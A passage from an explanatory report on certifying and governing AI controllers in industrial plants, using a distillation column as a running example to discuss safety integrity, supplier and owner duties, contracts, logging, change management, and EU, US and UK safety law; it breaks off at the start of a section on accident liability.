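Their example of AI advice to cut back turbine maintenance would fit level C of TR 5469, because less maintenance leads to more demands on the reactor's safety systems. A review limited to AI inside the safety system would miss this case.

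The NRC's scale of autonomy, which has no counterpart in IEC's integrity levels, helps show how much of a safety argument depends on people. But neither the paper nor the scale gives a failure rate for a trained model. A nuclear plant's owner who wanted to use one in a shutdown function would face the same gaps in specification and evidence as the column's owner.

### Whether certification blocks safer systems

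One argument against strict certification is that it could keep a less reliable safeguard in place. Suppose an AI trip misses one upset in 50, while operators fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, as HSE assumes. The AI would fail one-fifth as often, but without an accepted way to certify it, a plant might keep relying on the operator. Some safety frameworks allow such comparisons. TR 5469 mentions the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what already exists.

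The modest version of this claim can be tested. About 150 demands without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than one in 50. Rejecting such evidence merely because the system learned from data would be hard to defend, especially since conventional software is certified without a measured rate of design errors.

But an average may not show how the failures cluster. If 500 plants use the same model, and it misreads a frozen flow sensor, all 500 have the same weakness. Operators at 500 plants are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. The model's 150 successes would also have to include the conditions in which operators do badly, or the comparison would favour the AI.

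Those who regard the standard's demands as a minimum can add that meeting them has never guaranteed safety. In the opinion piece *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, Bouvier (2026) argues that manufacturers of increasingly autonomous machines must put safety and accountability ahead of regulatory compliance. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at DNV, a company that sells certification, takes a position between the two camps. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026), he argues that industry cannot wait for AI to become faultless or fully predictable, and should build systems that detect AI errors and limit their consequences. His example is an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and chooses a course with a higher risk of collision, which the rest of the system then has to correct.

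Certification requirements still let the plant add the AI trip to the column alongside the conventional one, as extra protection that the safety calculation does not count. TR 5469 places AI of this kind at level C if its failure is not critical. The model might shut the column down earlier in some cases, and the 13-bar trip would still be there if the model missed something. The owner would have to pay for both trips and accept some unnecessary shutdowns. Even at level C, a class III model would still lack a recognised method.

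The humanoid is a harder case because it has no conventional alternative to run alongside the AI. Strict rules could keep such a robot away from people even if it would injure fewer of them than the forklift it replaced. Its developers would need evidence of that. At SIL 1, a fleet of 100 robots could gather the failure-free hours needed in about four months, if nobody changed the software and the robots worked in conditions like those in customers' factories.

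## Dividing duties among developer, supplier, integrator and plant owner

Test results for an AI controller apply only to the software version and equipment tested. On the distillation column, up to seven companies can change the software or the equipment, and none of them knows everything that matters for safety.

### Who knows what

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assigns engineering duties to model developers, hardware makers, integrators, operators and maintenance providers. These duties help people trace what happened, but they do not settle legal liability. The table extends this division of duties to everyone involved with the column.

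| Party | Knows best | Can change | Should document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How training worked, where the model failed in tests | The trained model | Versions, training data, known weaknesses |
| AI supplier | How the product uses the model, faults that other customers report | Software, updates, default settings | Contents of each release, discovered faults |
| Equipment maker | How its valves, sensors and controllers behave | Their design and built-in software | Mechanical and electrical hazards |
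| Integrator | How signals pass between the AI and the DCS | Connections, range and step checks | Interface tests, operating limits |
| Cloud host | Outages and access to its servers | Servers, networks | Security duties, interruptions |
| Plant owner | The site's hazards and production plans | Whether the AI runs, its limits, staffing | Hazard analysis, approvals |
| Maintenance contractor | The actual condition of the equipment | Sensors, valves, calibration | Repairs and replaced parts |
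| Operator | How the column is behaving on this shift | Setpoints, switching the AI off | Interventions and the reasons for them |

The column's AI runs on a server at the plant, so a cloud host might only store data and retrain the model. One company can also fill several roles. Tan and Hoffmann (2026) note in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that industrial companies often supply both AI applications and the technology that runs them. Tan and Hoffmann work for ABB, which sells industrial automation.

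The supply chain gets longer when an agent runs on a general-purpose language model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes separate companies that develop such models, host them, adapt them and build them into products, and finds that this puts more distance between the developer's work and any eventual harm. Unlike the developer of the column's controller, who knows that it will control a column, the developer of a language model may not know that a plant is using it.

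### Where knowledge and control come apart

Even a specialised developer knows little about the individual plant. Tan and Hoffmann point out that engineers adapt machines of the same type to different purposes, so data from one machine cannot simply be combined with data from another. They add that plants are overhauled every few years without anyone updating the engineering data. A developer who builds a simulator from the column's drawings may therefore simulate a condenser that the plant has since replaced.

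The plant owner knows the condenser but usually cannot examine the model. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) forbid customers from extracting model information except through functions that Siemens provides or authorises. Customers also may not use the AI services to develop or train another company's AI. A plant owner might therefore need Siemens' permission to train an independent model to check the first one.

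*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not learn of a risk: a company in the chain keeps it confidential, the company doesn't know it has created the risk, or the risk arises only when several companies' products work together. Some risks are therefore unknown to every party. For example, suppose the maintenance contractor fits a temperature sensor that averages its readings over three minutes, while the AI supplier trained the model for a sensor that responds within seconds. Both products work as specified, but the AI keeps adding steam after the column has warmed up.

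### Responsibility matrices

A responsibility matrix lists tasks and names who does each one. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends agreeing on the matrix before the AI goes into use, because afterwards the parties may blame each other or the algorithm. The tasks listed in the survey include design, validation, approval, daily operation, independent audit and incident response.

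General frameworks may leave out some of the companies involved. TrustThink's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises a US Homeland Security framework with five roles: cloud provider, AI developer, infrastructure owner, civil society and the public sector. The integrator and the maintenance contractor have no role of their own. A matrix for the column might look like this:

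| Task | Does the work | Approves | Must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the AI's limits | Control engineer | Safety engineer | AI supplier, operators |
| Test a new model version | AI supplier, integrator | Control engineer | Safety engineer |
| Put a version into use | Integrator | Plant manager | Operators, maintenance contractor |
| Replace a sensor that the AI reads | Maintenance contractor | Control engineer | AI supplier |
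| Watch for drift | Control engineer | Plant manager | AI supplier |
| Switch the AI off | Operator | Nobody | Control engineer, AI supplier |
| Warn of a discovered fault | AI supplier | Nobody | Every plant that uses the model |

Each task has at most one approver, because two approvers can each assume that the other has checked. The last two tasks need no approval because waiting for it could be dangerous. The plant can test the matrix by asking whom the supplier would phone if it found a serious fault at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and whether that person could disconnect the AI.

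### What contracts say about AI

A responsibility matrix binds another company only if the contract includes it. CISA and its partners list terms for plant owners to negotiate, but a supplier's standard terms can be very different, as Siemens' AI terms show.

| Subject | Advice from CISA and its partners | Siemens' standard AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI features | The supplier gives explicit details, including where the models run | Cover services that Siemens identifies as using AI |
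| Discovered faults | The supplier reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | No clause |
| Switching AI off | The contract sets the conditions and leaves control with the customer | No clause |
| Data | A policy covers location, communication paths, encryption and storage | Siemens may collect usage data; it may use information derived from customer content to improve products only in aggregated form |
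| Checking output | People take part in critical decisions | The customer reviews output before relying on it |

The Siemens terms supplement a main agreement, and an individual order may add the missing clauses. But a plant owner who accepted only the standard AI terms would not get those clauses.

The clause on checking output suits advisory AI but not the column's controller, whose setpoints reach the DCS before anyone could review them. A workable alternative would make the owner responsible for setting and testing the limits, and the supplier responsible for the model's performance within them. Siemens' general terms instead make the customer "solely responsible" for the results of using Siemens products and services.

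Remote access needs its own contract clause because a supplier may use it to install updates. Under Siemens' *Services Supplemental Terms* (2023), a customer who provides the connection must keep it secure, and Siemens excludes liability for its use. Terms can also change during a subscription. Siemens' *Digital Services Supplemental Terms* generally rule out changes that materially harm the customer's rights, with exceptions for matters such as new features and legal compliance.

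If a cloud host is involved, CISA and its partners recommend contract clauses on AI security, incident response and audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps that affect their use. For instance, a report on the security of a data centre would not cover what the column does when the connection fails.

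A plant owner may refuse to share operating data because it reveals production methods, but a supplier who never sees the data cannot detect that the model is getting worse. The owner could let the supplier use the column's data only to monitor and retrain that column's model.

For the column, the owner might ask the supplier to commit to reporting dangerous faults within 24 hours, installing nothing without written approval, keeping the previous version available for a year, and continuing its support if an operator switches the AI off.

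### Component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum contents for AI SBOMs, including each model's version, producer, known limitations and predecessor models, and the origin of its training data.

The list also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if even one learned value changes. The column's control engineer can calculate the hash of the file on the server and compare it with the hash of the file the plant approved. If they differ, someone has replaced or altered the model.

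The working group considered including the AI's level of autonomy in the component list but left it out, partly because countries may deal with it in other ways, such as safety rules. Two plants could therefore have the same component list even if one shows the model's output on a screen and the other sends it to a valve. The plant owner needs to record separately where the model's output goes.

### Event logs

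After an upset, investigators need to know what input the AI received, what it tried to do and what the plant did. *Physical AI* recommends records that link the model's identity to its decisions, the actions carried out, the safety settings and any human interventions. It distinguishes the action a model proposes from the command the system accepts and the physical result. CISA and its partners add that the AI should have its own identity in the log, so that nobody mistakes its commands for an operator's.

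One entry for the column might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:00 |
| Model | Version 3, with the hash of its file |
| Inputs | Base temperature 118.6 °C, pressure 10.1 bar, both four seconds old |
| AI's command | Raise steam from 10.4 to 10.7 tonnes an hour |
| DCS response | Rejected, because the step exceeds 0.2 tonnes |
| Human intervention | None |
| Steam flow one minute later | 10.4 tonnes an hour |

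A log would need to record both the AI's command and the steam flow to show that the AI had tried to increase the steam but the flow had not increased.

The AI server and the DCS also need synchronised clocks. Suppose the AI cuts the steam one minute after the cooling fails, but its clock is two minutes slow. The log will place the cut one minute before the failure, and investigators may conclude that the AI caused the upset. The plant owner should keep its own copy of the log, because the supplier has an interest in what it shows.

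### Updating the column's model

Suppose the AI supplier offers version 4 of the column's model and expects it to cut steam use by 2 per cent. Installing it requires a management-of-change review. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, counts "computer program revisions" as equipment changes in its guidelines. Only a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a failed server for an identical one, is exempt. The AI can change setpoints within its approved range without a review, but widening that range requires one.

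OSHA's process safety rule requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes. Before any change, these procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.

| Step | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Release | The supplier delivers version 4 with a component list, test results and known weaknesses | AI supplier |
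| 2. Change request | The control engineer answers the five questions | Control engineer |
| 3. Hazard review | Engineers and operators look for new dangers, such as running closer to the pressure limit | Safety engineer |
| 4. Simulator tests | The integrator tests cooling failures, stuck sensors and lost connections | Integrator, then control engineer |
| 5. Shadow running | Version 4 reads live data for two weeks while version 3 controls the column | Control engineer, shift supervisor |
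| 6. Approval | Three departments review the results, and operators on every shift receive training | Heads of operations, maintenance and safety, then plant manager |
| 7. Trial | Version 4 controls the column for 30 days, with steam limited to 9.5 to 10.5 tonnes an hour | Shift supervisor, at the start |
| 8. Decision | The plant keeps version 4 or returns to version 3 | Plant manager |

Running version 4 on old data cannot replace the simulator tests. *Physical AI* explains that recorded data cannot show how a changed controller would perform, because different actions would have produced different measurements. If version 4 had added steam at 10:00, the temperatures at 10:05 would have differed from the recorded ones. Shadow running has the same weakness because version 3 is still controlling the column.

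Shadow running helps engineers find disagreements between the two versions under real conditions. Over two weeks, each version would produce 20,160 pairs of setpoints. If their steam setpoints differ noticeably in 1 per cent of cases, engineers have about 200 cases to examine. At two minutes each, that takes less than seven hours.

During the trial, the operator can switch off the AI at any time and let conventional control take over, so engineers can restore version 3 without hurrying. They need to restore everything that belonged with it, because *Physical AI* treats a release as a package that includes the model, data processing, controller settings and calibration. Suppose version 3 was built for pressure measured relative to the atmosphere, while version 4 was built for absolute pressure, which is about one bar higher. If engineers restore only the old model file, version 3 will receive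 a reading of 11 bar when the column is at 10, and may cut the steam unnecessarily.

The trial also needs an end date. OSHA warns that uncontrolled temporary changes tend to become permanent and have caused catastrophes. If nobody signs the last step within 30 days, the plant should return to version 3 automatically.

A supplier who can update the model remotely could bypass the process. The contract should forbid this, and the server could be set to start only models whose hashes are on the plant's approved list. Updating a model that performs a safety function may also require a new certificate.

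### When nobody decided on a change

A model can drift without a new release or change form to prompt the plant to review it. An article in CyberScoop gives the example of ageing refinery equipment, which can lead a model to predict failure thresholds that are too low. The refining journal PTQ (2026) describes how outdated models gradually move operating targets away from the process's real limits, while staff accept the difference as normal variation.

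Suppose the column needs half a per cent more steam per tonne of product each month. An engineer who compares each month with the previous one will probably see nothing unusual, but after a year the column will use about 6 per cent more steam per tonne than when the plant approved the model. The engineer should therefore compare current performance with performance at approval. An alert set at 3 per cent would go off after about six months.

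The alert should start management of change, just as a supplier's release would. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts a changed process value and new knowledge about the chemicals among the changes that can affect accident risk. For the column, the control engineer opens a change request and asks the maintenance contractor to inspect the condenser. The safety engineer checks whether the AI's limits are still suitable. The plant manager then decides whether to clean the condenser, retrain the model, tighten the limits or switch off the AI.

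The order of repairs matters. If the supplier retrains the model on data from a dirty condenser and the contractor then cleans the condenser, the retrained model will be wrong for the clean condenser. The contractor has to tell the supplier about the cleaning, even though the two may have no contract with each other.

*Scaling AI Responsibly Across Industrial Operations*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, recommends retraining the model on a fixed schedule and logging its decisions as carefully as other plant changes. But the schedule has to leave the plant time to review each new version. Shadow running and the trial take 44 days on the column, so a supplier who retrained the model every month would release the next version before the plant had finished testing the last.

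Operators can also change how the plant runs without anyone reviewing it. Tan and Hoffmann warn that plant staff will switch off software the first time it produces a wrong result they cannot explain. An operator must be free to do this, but if the AI stays off for weeks, the plant has changed its method of control and should review that change too.

### Who should carry the duty

One position is that the plant owner should be responsible because it alone sees the whole plant. It knows what is stored beside the equipment, how many operators are on duty and which repairs are overdue. Risks from the way products interact appear only at the site, and only the plant owner can stop the process. Making one company responsible also prevents the others from blaming one another.

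This division made more sense when the plant's own engineers could read the control logic. Liu and colleagues describe traditional control systems as general platforms on which the user develops and commissions the program for each task. With a learned controller, the supplier provides the behaviour as well as the platform, so the owner is responsible for logic it didn't write and may not be allowed to inspect.

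The opposing view is that those who design and update the AI should bear the duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, and that this can fail when users lack practical control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that naming a customer as the owner of an AI system does not make the customer responsible for parts it cannot control.

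Suppliers are also more likely to discover rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100 years of operation, the owner of one plant will probably never see it, however careful they are. A supplier whose model runs in 200 plants will learn of it about twice a year, provided the plants report it. But the supplier cannot know that one of those plants has a worn shut-off valve or only one operator at night.

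*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a better division, which allocates responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own responsibility. On the column, the owner should decide whether the AI runs, set its limits and maintain the separate trip. The supplier should answer for the model's tested performance, disclose its weaknesses and warn every customer about faults. The integrator should answer for the connection between the model and the column. If the supplier withholds information, the owner should treat the model as untested and limit it accordingly.

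This division of duties depends on bargaining power. A large refinery may be able to negotiate notice of faults and control over updates, while a small plant may have to accept standard terms or find another supplier. The small plant can still limit the model to advising operators.

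## What safety law requires of each company

The law gives an industrial plant and its AI supplier some duties that no contract can remove, although a small plant may have to accept whatever contract the supplier offers. In the European Union, these duties depend mainly on what the AI is for, what happens when it fails and what kind of equipment it is part of.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has fewer. For the distillation column, the AI supplier is the provider and the plant owner is the deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, narrowed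 them slightly and changed them so that they no longer apply directly to machinery.

### Which AI counts as high-risk

Industrial AI can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the infrastructure it helps to run.

| | AI in regulated products | AI in critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Safety components of products such as lifts and pressure vessels | Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in digital infrastructure |
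| Extra condition | The product needs assessment by an outside body | The infrastructure is critical under EU law |
| High-risk rules apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Under the Omnibus, a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

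The narrowing is therefore smaller than it first appears. AI is no longer high-risk merely because it is inside a regulated product, but a supplier cannot avoid the rules by calling a dangerous controller an optimiser.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A failure can be a wrong or late output, a loss of service or gradual drift. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count.

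Most older systems are exempt. If a supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system until the design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, version 4 of the column's model could fall under the full rules while version 3 stayed exempt, which would give the supplier a reason to delay improvements.

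### What the provider and the deployer must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, document the design, test accuracy and cybersecurity, and write instructions for use. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider builds the oversight measures into the product or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 also lists automation bias as something the overseers should be aware of.

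Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so closed-loop control is lawful. It also sets no time limit for intervention, but oversight must be effective and suit the risk and the system's autonomy. If the column's controller were high-risk, its supplier could hardly rely on an operator who needs nearly eleven minutes to stop a pressure rise that becomes hazardous in ten. Holding the steam at its last setting during a cooling failure would not meet the requirement for a safe stop either.

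Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A plant that tells its operators to supervise the AI but reprimands them for switching it off would not meet this requirement. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

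The system must log events automatically, and each company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short to detect slow changes. The column's steam use rises by about 6 per cent over a year, and by the end of that year a plant that kept logs for only six months would have none from when it approved the model.

### When another company becomes the provider

The AI Act has no separate role for an integrator. Under Article 25, an integrator, a plant owner or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

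- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk.

Suppose a water utility buys software that forecasts demand and connects it to the equipment that adds chlorine. If a wrong dose could harm people, the utility may have turned a forecasting tool into a safety component. It would then have to produce technical documentation for a model it did not train.

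A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. So if the original assessment covers monthly retraining on the same sensors within stated performance limits, for example, a retrained version need not count as a substantial modification.

The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Siemens' standard AI terms contain no clause on discovered faults, so a customer could obtain information under this duty that the contract does not provide. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the supplier of the forecasting software could avoid it with one sentence in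 its documentation.

Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with the companies that supply their models, tools and components. These agreements must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The European Union exempted free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models. It also introduced fines for breaching these duties to cooperate.

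### What machinery law requires

Before the Omnibus, a machine with a high-risk AI safety component would have fallen under both the AI Act and machinery law. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products for which the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

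The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It already contains rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

If such behaviour comes from machine learning and performs a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify the safety component without a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. When the AI is built into a machine and not sold separately, the notified body assesses only the AI system.

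The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For instance, a robot may learn a faster route between two conveyors, but not one that could injure people by passing closer to them. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Where relevant, it must also tell operators what it is about to do and why.

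Manufacturers must enable two kinds of log. One records interventions and new versions of safety software, and covers five years after each upload. The other records data on safety-related decisions made by software in self-evolving machines, and this data must be kept for one year. Both logs are solely for proving compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

Other companies can also take on the duties of a manufacturer. A factory that builds a machine for its own use is the manufacturer of that machine. An integrator that joins several machines into one working line and sells the line under its own name is the manufacturer of the line. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of business becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine or the affected part.

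But "substantial modification" has a narrower meaning here than in the AI Act. The change must be unplanned, must create or increase a risk, and must require either new guards that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Suppose a factory retrains a robot's model, and the robot then moves less predictably. If the factory believes no new guards are needed and adds none, it may conclude that it has not become the manufacturer. Its risk assessment would have to show that this conclusion is correct.

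### Whether the AI duties are equivalent

Ståhl and Romani (2026) oppose the move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. They argue that machinery law currently contains "no equivalent AI-specific obligations" and that nobody knows how fully the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards.

The Machinery Regulation contains AI-specific obligations, including limits on learning and a requirement for outside assessment, but the unions are right that these are not equivalent to the AI Act's. The table compares the two laws on the main subjects where they differ.

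| Subject | AI Act | Machinery Regulation now | Must the delegated act cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Quality criteria for training and test data | No specific rule | Yes |
| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the AI | Stop controls, correction at any time | Yes |
| Quality management | Required for every provider | Required under some assessment procedures | Yes |
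| Monitoring after sale | A planned monitoring system | Sample tests and a register of complaints where appropriate | Yes |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities | Inform the authorities if a machine presents a risk | Yes |
| Company that uses the AI | Trained overseers, monitoring, information for workers | No equivalent duties | No |

The last row supports a stronger objection than the unions' general charge. The delegated act must cover the design of human oversight, but it need not cover the deployer's duty to appoint competent people and give them authority. Employers will still have duties under general workplace safety law, but these are less specific about AI.

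The complaint about timing is weaker. Ståhl and Romani warn that the safeguards could remain unsettled until August 2028, but the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for other regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Moving machinery to a separate law therefore adds no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline. If the Commission is late or leaves requirements out, machinery will have weaker rules than lifts or pressure vessels.

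Gazete Makina's *European Union AI Act Weakens Fundamental Safety for Industrial Workers* reports that unions also object to the Machinery Regulation cutting the categories that need mandatory outside assessment from 25 to six. The regulation does list six, but two of them cover self-evolving safety AI. For another 19 categories, including woodworking saws and presses, manufacturers may assess themselves only if they apply recognised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Critics may reasonably want stricter rules for these machines, but the change did not remove outside assessment for self-evolving safety AI, which worries them most.

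The machinery industry replies that it faced two sets of rules for the same risk. According to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machinery association VDMA argued that machine safety, including the use of AI, was already strictly regulated, and that simplifying the rules need not create gaps. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry group, claims that ending double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year.

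That estimate is roughly 15 to 25 times a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs for a company that can use its existing management systems. The Commission figure is quoted in *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) by ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, which believes the true cost is higher. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so the difference between them does not show how much the move will save.

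EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reports that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, but that the result depends on what the delegated act contains. Until that act is in place, the existing machinery safety requirements still apply. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. While those standards are missing, Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to assess risks against the current state of science and technology.

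### An AI brake on a forklift

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. The driver stops the vehicle just in time. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation covers this brake. The brake is intended to prevent collisions, so the Omnibus's narrower definition does not exclude it. If the AI counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it and the forklift must record data on its safety decisions. A national authority could request that record, but the regulation gives the driver and the workers' safety representative no right to see it. The AI Act's logging rules would not have given them that right either.

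The rules are harder to apply to a model that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, a frozen model does not evolve, so the rules for self-evolving AI would not apply. Under that reading, a manufacturer that built its own brake could assess the whole forklift alone, because forklifts are not on the regulation's list of machines that need special assessment.

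This reading would also affect the delegated act, which has to cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act. To be high-risk, the AI must be part of a product that requires outside assessment, or be such a product itself. A brake with a frozen model might therefore fall outside both the current AI rules and the future ones, even though freezing the model does not prevent it from failing to detect a person. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by confirming that "self-evolving" includes behaviour learned before sale.

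A warehouse owner who adds an AI brake to an old forklift may legally become its manufacturer. If sudden braking could tip the forklift and the owner has to add measures to keep it stable, the change probably meets the definition of a substantial modification. The owner would then have to carry out the assessment and declare that the modified forklift complies.

### An AI controller in a water utility

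An AI controller at a water utility might set the pumps to save electricity and also decide how much chlorine to add. The AI Act may treat these two tasks differently.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, identifies three conditions in the Commission's draft for the high-risk rules for infrastructure to apply. The AI must be intended as a safety component, it must be used to manage and operate the water supply, and the utility must be a designated "critical entity" under EU law. If two utilities buy the same controller and only one is designated, the rules apply only to that one. A utility does not have to tell its supplier that it is designated, and can demand compliance when it orders the system.

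The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk, along with a system that predicts sewage overflows that could affect drinking water. Neither moves any equipment. Tools that only optimise performance are generally not high-risk. The legal boundary therefore differs from the one between AI that advises and AI that controls.

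Under this guidance, the pump controller is probably not high-risk if separate equipment keeps the water pressure within safe limits. The chlorine controller is harder to classify. An explanatory passage in the AI Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. If the utility depends on the AI for every dose, the AI is necessary and so might not count as a safety component. That would be strange, because greater dependence on the controller makes its failure more dangerous.

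The final text of the Omnibus, adopted after the Commission published its draft, has a better test. It makes AI a safety component if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A chlorine controller that could poison people or leave harmful bacteria in the water should therefore count as high-risk. It might not if an independent limit on the dose reliably prevented both too much chlorine and too little.

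The Commission's examples do not always provide a clear boundary. They include AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions, but exclude AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, and a supplier could describe the same product either way.

If the chlorine controller is high-risk, its provider can assess compliance without a notified body, because the AI Act allows this for infrastructure. The rules apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030.

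### The distillation column

The column is a pressure vessel, and the AI Act's high-risk rules still apply directly to pressure equipment. An AI trip that detected a cooling failure and shut off the steam would clearly have a safety function. The Commission's examples include AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

The AI controller only optimises the column, so whether it counts as a safety component depends on what its failure could do. The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. A controller that can run the column at 12 bar makes the column reach its design pressure ten times as often, which looks like endangerment. A ceiling of 10.5 bar that the AI cannot change would reduce the risk and give the plant owner a much better argument that the controller is not a safety component, which could also reduce the legal burden.

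It is also unclear whether the controller is part of the product. EU law requires outside assessment of a large vessel at this pressure, so the column itself meets that condition. The Commission's draft accepts that a later add-on or remote service can be a safety component. But EU pressure-equipment law does not cover equipment that users assemble on site under their own responsibility, as is common in industrial plants. A controller the supplier sells as part of a complete distillation unit is therefore more likely to fall under the Act than one the plant owner connects to an old column.

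If the controller is a safety component of the product, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, unless the supplier was already selling the same type. The rules may be less demanding by then. The European Union told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, any of the Act's requirements that product laws already cover equally well, so that companies don't have to meet both.

Machinery law adds few requirements because the column has no moving parts, although its pumps are machinery. Even if the controller falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, the plant owner still has duties under EU law on worker protection and, where the site holds enough dangerous material, on major accidents. These duties concern the whole plant and apply whether or not the controller contains AI.

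### The United States and Britain

American workplace safety law places duties primarily on the employer, here the plant owner. OSHA's process safety rule would apply to the column if the process contained at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas. The owner would have to analyse the hazards and review that analysis at least every five years, train operators, maintain the equipment, and investigate serious incidents and near misses. The rule has no special category for AI, but installing the controller would require a management-of-change review.

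Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers. A more specific rule requires forklift users to get the manufacturer's written approval for any change that affects capacity and safe operation. A warehouse would need this approval to add an AI brake, whereas under EU law it might itself be treated as the manufacturer. Federal workplace rules do not directly cover state and local government employees, so protection at a city-owned water utility depends partly on the state.

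In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive says this law already applies to AI. It expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and to control those risks, including cyberattacks. Companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work also have duties. The Act's wording covers machinery, equipment and their components, so it is less clear how it applies to a model supplied on its own as a download.

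Under the British and American approach, there is no need to dispute whether the column's controller is a "safety component", because the plant owner has to manage the danger either way. But the owner may have to assess a model that it cannot inspect. The Omnibus gives some companies in the EU rights to documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. Neither country's approach gives the owner these rights, so the owner has to negotiate for them in the contract.

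## Who pays and who is blamed after an accident

A plant owner can negotiate for test records and fault warnings before an accident. Once someone is hurt, liability law determines which company pays, while investigators, prosecutors and the public decide whom to blame. A company may owe compensation even if it was careful, and an operator who owes nothing may still lose their job or face a criminal charge.

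### An accident on the column

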